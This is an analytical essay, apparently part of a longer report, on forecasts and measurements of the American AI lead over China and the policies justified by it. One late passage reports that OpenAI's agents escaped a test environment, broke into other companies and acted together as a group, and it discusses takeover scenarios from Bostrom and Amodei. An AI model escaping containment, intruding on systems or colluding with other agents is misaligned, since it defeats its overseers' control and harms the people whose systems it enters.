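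People still dispute whether the predicted harm followed. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has long defended open models, thinks GLM-5.3 did reach the level of Mythos Preview. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". After "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, he largely stood by his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), but admitted he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word. He expected an expensive and laborious change in how companies handle software, not the collapse of public infrastructure.

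A wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence, because it can mean defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he warns that thefts from such exchanges were common long before these models. His claim about April has a more basic weakness. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners had been finding and repairing flaws for twenty weeks, and in April all of those flaws would still have been open to attackers.

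## Estimates and measurements of the American AI lead, 2017 to 2026

Claude Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a lead of a few months in one skill. The wider American lead over China in AI has lasted for years, and people have forecast its end since at least 2017. These forecasts are harder to score than forecasts of the Soviet bomb, because no single event like a bomb test will show that China has caught up. Forecasters may judge the lead by the best chatbot, the supply of chips or the number of patents, and China can be behind on one and ahead on another in the same year.

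### Forecasts that have come due

Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, made the best-known forecast at a conference on 1 November 2017. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he said that China would catch up by 2020, be "better than us" by 2025 and dominate by 2030. Washington Examiner's *Google* explains that he took these dates from the Chinese government's stated goals, so in effect he was forecasting that China would meet them. *Google Exec* (2017) adds a condition, that China would pull ahead if America did not change its mindset. In the same talk, Schmidt said that the American lead would continue "over the next five years", as quoted in pbokelly's *Eric Schmidt says US could fail in the AI competition with China* (2017), which is hard to reconcile with China catching up by 2020.

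Both dates for catching up were too early. Epoch AI found that Americans built every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale. If China has still not caught up in December 2026, the ratio of actual to forecast time will be at least 2.9 for the 2020 date and 1.8 for the five-year forecast. A more generous scoring would use February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 briefly matched the best American system, according to Stanford University's AI Index as reported in Business Today (2026). The ratios would then be 2.3 and about 1.5. Most forecasts of the Soviet bomb erred in the opposite direction from Schmidt's, with dates that were too late and ratios well below 1.

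He did better on other measures. Rogelberg (2026), also writing about the AI Index, notes that China leads the world in AI patents, publications and robot installations.

Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in March 2021 warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. In May 2024 he told CNBC that the United States was probably two or three years ahead, but that December he told ABC that China had caught up in the previous six months. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two countries has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, which matches neither estimate.

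In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned that American labs would lose their key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security. That period ended in June 2026. Chinese labs have stayed close behind American ones, but the public evidence is mostly about copying the output of American models. A successful theft of research secrets might leave no public evidence.

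In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that DeepSeek had come close to matching American models that were seven to ten months older. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have such AI. Their lead might be temporary, but he thought it could last because AI would help build better AI.

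RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, first published in April 2025, forecast that China would probably match American models within the year, although the United States would keep a large advantage in compute. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's and Moonshot's leading models scored about 145, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. The forecast failed on Epoch's index but nearly came true on Stanford's figures, where Chinese and American models had "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025".

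| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Measure implied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | Nov 2017 | China catches up by 2020 | AI in general | too early |
| Schmidt | Nov 2017 | American lead lasts five more years | AI in general | too early |
| Schmidt | Nov 2017 | China ahead by 2025 | AI in general | wrong on the best models, right on patents and robots |
| Schmidt | Nov 2017 | China dominates by 2030 | the AI industry | not yet due |
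| National Security Commission | Mar 2021 | China could lead within a decade | AI in general | due in 2031 |
| Schmidt | May 2024 | United States 2–3 years ahead | unstated | too long |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | key secrets leak within 12–24 months | theft | no public evidence either way |
| Amodei | Jan 2025 | very powerful AI by 2026–27, in China too only if it gets millions of chips | best models and chips | due at the end of 2027 |
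| RAND | Apr 2025 | China matches American models in 2025 | best models | nearly true on Stanford's figures, false on Epoch AI's index |

Forecasts about Chinese chipmaking have been wrong in both directions. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, hoping to hold Chinese factories at about the 14-nanometre level. Less than a year later, Huawei was selling a phone with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip. But China fell far short of its plan to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed by 2025. The Soviet missile programme similarly had an early first success followed by slow production. For frontier AI, production volume matters more than when the first chip appears, because training a model takes many thousands of chips.

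### Measuring a lead in months

Most researchers measure the gap by finding when an American model first matched the best Chinese model's score. This lag is how long ago American models reached China's current level, whereas the lead is the time China would need to reach the current American level. The two are equal only if China makes that progress as quickly as the United States did.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, draw out what this means for anyone who wants American companies to slow down. They divide China's abilities into those it produces with its own chips, people and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, copied outputs and spying. If the Americans stopped for six months and China depended only on its own resources, a seven-month lag could shrink to one month. If China depended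 on having American models to copy, it would slow down too. Two countries with the same lag today could therefore have very different leads.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. It is shortest when a new Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches American models that are four months old at the time. The company's lag will grow from four months to ten between releases, and average seven. News articles tend to appear on release day, when the lag is four months.

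Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. At the end of 2025 they were about eight months behind, or 9 points on the index. A newer Epoch AI comparison covers open-weight models from any country, though many of the strongest are Chinese. Since January 2026 these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. So the gap in months may have halved while the gap in ability hardly changed, because models now improve faster.

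#### How the American government tests Chinese models

In April 2026 CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, the US government's standards institute, examined DeepSeek's V4 Pro. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about 8 months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed level with American models only two months old.

CAISI used a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. A model with ability $\theta_i$ solves a task of difficulty $\delta_j$ with probability

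$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}.$$

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by $3^{2.3}$, or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

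The two evaluations differ mainly in which tests they include. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved them all. On graduate-level science questions, they scored 90 and 96 per cent. Tests this easy cannot show much of a gap, and companies can also train for tests that are public. The gap was larger on two private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 on a programming test that CAISI built, and they scored 46 and 79 on abstract reasoning problems.

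CAISI has an interest in the result, since NIST describes it as part of the effort to advance American leadership in AI. But its figure of eight months deserves more weight than DeepSeek's figure of two months, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions.

#### Votes and percentages

Other rankings rely on people's preferences. On the website Arena, users choose between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes determine the models' scores. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 1,679 for front-end coding, such as designing web pages, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, according to The Decoder. A 48-point lead means users should prefer Kimi K3's answer about 57 per cent of the time. Votes on web pages do not reveal gaps in difficult mathematics. On the hardest problems in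 a mathematics test called FrontierMath, Kimi K3 got about 39 per cent right, while some American models came close to 90.

Several of the most quoted figures are percentages. The AI Index found that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model led its Chinese rivals by 2.7 per cent in Arena scores. A percentage this small doesn't establish a near tie, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If the scores are near 1,500, then 2.7 per cent is about 40 points. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every score without changing its predictions of which model users would prefer, and the same gap would become 8 per cent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of 6 per cent for June, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave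 about 3 per cent. Such figures may show a trend if the method stays the same, but converting them into months requires knowing how fast scores rise.

All these measures cover models that outsiders can test. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, Froman (2026) notes that the leading American companies do not release their most advanced models to the public. The gap between the two countries' unreleased models could be larger than any published figure, or smaller if Chinese labs also hold models back.

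#### The ratio of compute

America's lead is much wider in compute than in models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. This comparison overstates China's disadvantage in the compute its companies can use, because they also run American chips, but understates its disadvantage in production, because Google and Amazon make chips too. Anthropic also cites an estimate that, if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

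A rough calculation shows how such a ratio might turn into months. Suppose ability depends on how much effective compute goes into a model, and that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year. A rival with $1/R$ as much is then behind by

$$\frac{\ln R}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

If $R$ is 11 and the leader's supply of training chips grows fourfold a year, the lag is about 21 months. If better methods also triple what each chip can achieve every year, and both sides learn them at once, $g$ is 12 and the lag falls to about 12 months. These growth rates are only illustrative, but the measured lag has usually been shorter than either result. Chinese labs must therefore be making up some of the difference by using more American technology than the ratio accounts for, getting more out of each chip, or both.

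| Measure | Period | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models on Epoch AI's index | 2023 to end of 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests of the same model | April 2026 | about 2 months |
| AI Index, Arena scores | March 2026 | 2.7 per cent |
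| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6 per cent |
| China Daily | October 2026 | about 3 per cent |
| Planned chip output, Nvidia to Huawei | 2026 | 25 to 1 |

### Did chip controls lengthen the gap?

The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the policy has not worked as intended, because the American lead over Chinese models fell from 12–14 months to roughly two or three while the controls tightened. The estimate of two or three months is doubtful, since CAISI's estimate from the same spring was about eight. But Epoch AI's averages do not suggest that the lead grew.

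A narrowing gap does not prove that the controls failed, because without them China might have caught up completely. The American effort to buy up the world's uranium, which slowed the Soviet bomb without stopping it, is hard to judge for the same reason.

Chinese executives complain about the chip shortage. According to Anthropic, one from a large cloud company told an interviewer that supplying the restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" impact. People who want to buy more chips have a reason to say this, but the complaints are frequent enough to take seriously. Kimi K3 is more ambiguous evidence. The White House said that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, Moonshot needed American chips to get as far as it did, and the controls did not stop it from using them.

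A better test began in November 2026, when a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who told Reuters that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. In the earlier example, a company whose releases match four-month-old American models lags by seven months on average if it releases every six months. If it releases once a year, its average lag is ten months, even if each new model is as close to the American ones at release as before.

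The same article reports that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against copying. An anonymous source predicted that the new chip rule might push the release into 2027. Because both obstacles arrived at about the same time, it will be hard to tell how much each contributes. Z.ai has partly worked around them with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, which has only 750 billion parameters but, by the company's account, performs like a model three or four times its size.

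### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

On 14 May 2026, Anthropic estimated that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. It thought the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they acted soon, but that the opportunity might not last.

Anthropic considers compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. More chips allow a lab to train larger models, serve more customers, and run more experiments. Those experiments lead to better methods, which make each chip more useful. Anthropic also expects models to help build their successors as they take over more of the research, which would turn an advantage in chips into a lasting lead in AI.

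Anthropic gives two reasons why China has nevertheless stayed close. The first is access to restricted chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

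The other is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models, which lets them skip much of the expensive work. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). McGuire says Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude, which fits the accusation, although a model could also pick up the habit from text on the internet. He adds that distillation can replace only part of the training process, so a lab that relies on it still needs chips.

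Anthropic expects the lag to grow if both channels are closed, so that a breakthrough by an American lab in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030. If both are open, it expects Chinese models to be only a few months behind.

For the forecast to come true, the lag would have to grow to between 1.7 and 3.4 times Epoch AI's average of seven months in about two years. The top of that range is well above the largest gap Epoch AI has recorded since 2023. Anthropic also assumes that few of the methods will leak by other routes, such as published papers or researchers changing jobs, and that Chinese chipmakers will stay far behind.

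Anthropic wrote that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open source and keeping their best models to themselves. This soon looked doubtful, because Moonshot and Z.ai both published the weights of their strongest models within four months. Anthropic competes with these companies and would gain from stricter limits on them, so its estimate of what limits can achieve needs independent evidence.

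### Is the lead already slipping?

Kimi K3 persuaded many people that the American lead had gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it cost 40 per cent less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and ranked above it in Arena's general ranking. In a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute rejected the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lead, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* put the new gap at "a matter of weeks". American officials had been growing less confident too. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the lead might be as short as three to six months, according to China Services Info.

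Kimi K3 surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, Fortune (2026) reported. Days before the release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Kimi K3 did less well in later tests. Moonshot had published 35 test results, and Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. In the British and American governments' cyber tests, it scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. McGuire put China six to eight months behind even after the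 release. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi wrote that a preliminary score put the model "exactly on the Chinese trend line" of Epoch AI's index. If that holds, the release changed opinions more than it changed the gap, and SemiAnalysis was still right in December, though only just.

Well-informed people also disagree, and many have something to gain. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind". The head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave them a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years. TheWhiteBox quotes both men. The Alibaba estimate is more informative because developers seldom gain customers by predicting that they will lose, although he might also have been pleading for more chips.

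The evidence suggests an American lead of roughly four to eight months for most of 2026, longer on hard private tests and shorter on public tests and in users' votes. That is smaller than the gap people assumed in 2023.

### Does the best model matter most?

Some people think the gap between American and Chinese models is the wrong thing to measure. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, government and other sectors, and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence. If so, a model several months old may be good enough for them.

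Customers often agree. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, compared using a frontier model for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". QOSHE's *How China Is Winning the Global AI Race* (2026) reports that another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, topped the usage rankings in spring 2026 on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models. In April, four of the six most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese.

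OpenRouter's rankings are a poor guide to the whole market because its users are mostly developers who shop around on price, and the rankings leave out the many people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. The price advantage of Chinese models also varies. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 costs more than some versions of the American flagship models.

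The United States ranks 24th in the world in generative AI use, with 28.3 per cent of people using it, compared with 61 per cent in Singapore, according to The Next Web (2026).

Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more widely, but it still ranks model quality first, because militaries can use a new ability, such as finding software flaws, within weeks. Compute would matter even if adoption mattered more than quality, because serving hundreds of millions of users takes a great many chips. For this reason, RAND thought the American advantage in compute would outlast any advantage in models.

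### What would settle it by 2028

These views can be tested if people agree on a measure beforehand. A reasonable one would be the average lag across 2028 on a fixed, CAISI-style set of tests, including private ones. Averaging over a year would stop either side from measuring the lag just after a release that favours its view. The thresholds below are judgements based on what each side has claimed.

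| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: closing the loopholes can produce a lead of 12–24 months | The United States largely stops smuggling, overseas access and distillation by the end of 2027, and the lag in 2028 is still under 12 months |
| Anthropic: without action, China will stay a few months behind | The loopholes stay open, and the lag passes 12 months anyway |
| McGuire: the American lead will grow by summer 2027 | The lag in summer 2027 is still 8 months or less |
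| Fedasiuk: China has caught up | The lag on private tests stays at 6 months or more through 2028 |
| Chan and others: wide use matters more than the best model | Cheap Chinese models handle most requests abroad, but customers still pay more for American models in their most valuable work, and the countries with those models pull ahead in productivity or security |

The test of Anthropic's first claim is the easiest to evade. Smugglers will always get some chips through, so if the lag is still short in 2028, Anthropic could say the government had not done enough. To prevent this, it would have to say now how many smuggled chips or how much distillation its forecast allows for. If the lag grows, critics could attribute it to American progress that would have happened without the controls. The best check on that explanation would be evidence from the Chinese labs, such as whether their delays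 begin when they lose access to chips and end when they find new ones.

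## What the AI lead has been used to justify, 2014 to 2026

For most of 2026 the United States led China in AI by about four to eight months, whereas its atomic monopoly lasted four years. Many people still treat the AI lead as urgent because they think a few months' lead in AI could be worth more than several years' lead in earlier weapons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for this view in *Superintelligence* (2014).

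### How large a lead would be decisive

Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, a position he called a decisive strategic advantage. The answer depends on how the project's lead compares with the length of the takeoff, his term for AI's transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish it before any other begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none may ever be far ahead. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could produce either outcome.

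To judge how long the lead might be, Bostrom looked at past races for atomic and hydrogen bombs, satellites, crewed spaceflight and long-range missiles. The leader was usually a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. The first American satellite, for example, went up four months after Sputnik. With a six-month lead, the leader would finish a three-month takeoff before its nearest rival began. If the takeoff lasted three years, the rival would begin when the leader was only a sixth of the way through. This comparison leaves out two effects that Bostrom also discussed. The leader may pull away as its AI speeds up its own research, and the rival may catch up by copying.

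These races are reasonable evidence about how long a lead might last. But none of them let the winner dominate the world, so they don't support the idea that a lead in AI could be turned into dominance.

Bostrom also asked whether a leader would use a decisive advantage, and considered the American atomic monopoly as a test. It is a poor test, because the United States had thirteen bombs in 1947, too few to give it a decisive advantage. A government that has one may not want power at any price, may doubt that a takeover would work, and may be unable to get its own officials and soldiers to go along. Bostrom expected these constraints to limit a superintelligent AI much less than they limit people.

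Bostrom worried most about an AI that would use the advantage for its own ends, while most policy arguments since have assumed that AI will obey whoever builds it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds both ideas in the writing of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but he treats the same systems as obedient tools of governments when he writes about China. Building such a system first is no advantage if nobody can control it.

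Americans who agree that the lead is short draw different conclusions. Some want to develop AI faster, some want to slow China down, and some want to use the lead to make AI safe. In 2026 Anthropic acted in support of each.

### Going faster

#### The Pentagon's strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered the armed forces to speed up their use of AI. In his strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". He told his staff that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

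In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may have meant agreement among offices, since he used it in a passage about working faster. Either way, he gave no estimate of either risk he was comparing.

Hegseth used the race to justify several orders in the memorandum. The armed forces were to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet every month and could waive any requirement not set by law. Officials were to remove obstacles in testing and certification, among other areas, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". His reasons for two other orders did not depend on having a rival. He wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" because he objected to suppliers restricting what the armed forces could do, and he barred models with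 ideological "tuning" because he thought it made them less truthful.

The 30-day rule is easier to defend than the rest. If the armed forces took six months to adopt a new model, most or all of a four-to-eight-month lead would be gone before any soldier used the model. But Hegseth gave no estimate of how far ahead the United States was or when its lead would end. Unlike a closing window, a race that lasts for the foreseeable future has no date on which the urgency should pass, so it can be used to justify waiving requirements indefinitely.

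Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objected that the strategy measures success by how fast the armed forces adopt new technology and ignores reliability. The objection is a little too strong, because Hegseth also asked for measures of how AI affects missions, but he made speed a focus of the monthly reports on his seven main projects.

#### Blocking state laws

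President Trump used the race as a reason to stop individual states from regulating AI. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he said the United States was competing with its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and called for a national policy that would burden companies as little as possible. He objected that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for new companies, that some states were making companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some were regulating business outside their borders. Only the first objection has much to do with speed. The order set up a group of government lawyers to challenge state laws in court.

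Earlier in 2025, members of Congress had tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. A lead measured in months cannot by itself justify a ten-year ban. A stronger argument is that conflicting rules waste effort whether or not China is close behind, and a single federal law could fix that without lowering the standard. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

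#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision as a response to a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

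In a separate post, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with competition. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they could help someone make a weapon, and more powerful models were available by the time longer studies were finished. The political climate had also turned against regulation. Finally, a company could not provide some of the planned safeguards alone, such as protecting its models against the most capable foreign intelligence services, which RAND considers impossible at present.

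Company representatives stressed competition more when they spoke to journalists. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many people who follow the company closely concluded that it had broken its word.

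The competitors in this argument include American companies, so the argument would apply even if China had no AI industry. It is also stronger against a long pause than a short one. OpenAI released a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, so a two-month pause could cost Anthropic first place. Losing first place for two months would not stop Anthropic from doing safety research, though a two-year pause might.

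Anthropic retained a weaker promise to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But if every company promises only to be as careful as its rivals, none has to act first, and each needs a way to check on the others. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which gives outsiders some of the information needed for such checks.

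### Slowing China down

The policy of holding China back also began with a claim about the lead. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. He argued that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Three weeks later the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It justified the restrictions by saying that China might use the chips for weapons, military planning and human rights abuses.

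According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 started with how anyone might misuse AI, but later focused on China and the fear that it would gain "unspecified advantages" by building artificial general intelligence first. "Unspecified" is a fair criticism of Sullivan's reasoning, since a policy of having the largest possible lead does not depend on what the lead is for.

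Chip controls take time to work because chips already sold remain in use. DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3, which it said it had trained on Nvidia's H800 chips. It probably bought those chips before the United States banned their sale in October 2023. In answers to questions from Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. Opponents of the controls can cite this as evidence that they failed, and supporters can cite it as a reason to have acted sooner. If a government waits until the last months of a window to restrict chip sales, most of the effect will come after the window has closed.

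#### The dispute over weaker chips

In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the controls, but in July it decided to allow the sales again. Supporters of the sales argued that Chinese companies would have less reason to develop their own chips if they could keep buying American ones. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* replied that China would seek self-reliance in any case, and that selling the H20 would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance".

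This dispute is about whether acting on the lead will shorten it. Anthropic is right that China wanted its own chip industry before 2022, since its plan to make 70 per cent of the chips it needed was already years old. But the industry also needed customers. Many Chinese companies preferred American chips, and the controls gave them a reason to buy from Huawei.

#### Amodei's two windows

In January 2026 Amodei made a more precise case for the controls. He said China was "several years behind" in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If both estimates are right, the controls will be most effective during that period. By September he was predicting that tighter measures would widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he called "the window when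 AI becomes geopolitically most important" (quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026).

The argument works only if both estimates are right. If very powerful AI arrives in 2040 instead of 2028, the controls will have widened the lead too early and given China more than a decade, and a strong motive, to build its own chip industry.

*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) lists the measures Amodei wanted. He asked the government to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on the remote use of data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule on remote use requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such a control can work faster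 than a ban on sales, because a company that rents its chips loses them when the rental ends.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted the restrictions because they would protect his company from Chinese open-source models. Anthropic stands to gain from tighter controls, and *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that it urged them again in July. But Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips, has an equally strong interest in looser controls, and neither company's motive shows whether the controls work.

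### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei had earlier described a way to combine export controls with caution. He told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that it was "absolutely correct" to worry that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He proposed using the controls to build a lead. If the United States was two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own AI safe. He admitted that this might be futile.

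By mid-2026 more people in the industry wanted the option of slowing down. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against new abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

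A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their request would not reduce the lead. OpenAI's statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

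#### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's runaway agents had worked together as a devoted group, which he thought could have been catastrophic if they had been more capable. He worried that such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, an estimate that can be checked between March and September 2027.

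His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He dismissed the calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. With current models, he thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

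According to Bauschard, Amodei also said that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. With a lead of 4 to 8 months, the United States would be 4 to 20 months short of the year or two he wants. Tighter chip controls or an agreement with China would have to make up the difference.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei again called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed a law based on five principles. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. The aim is to stop AI from building its own successors faster than people can check them.

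#### How many months each proposal buys

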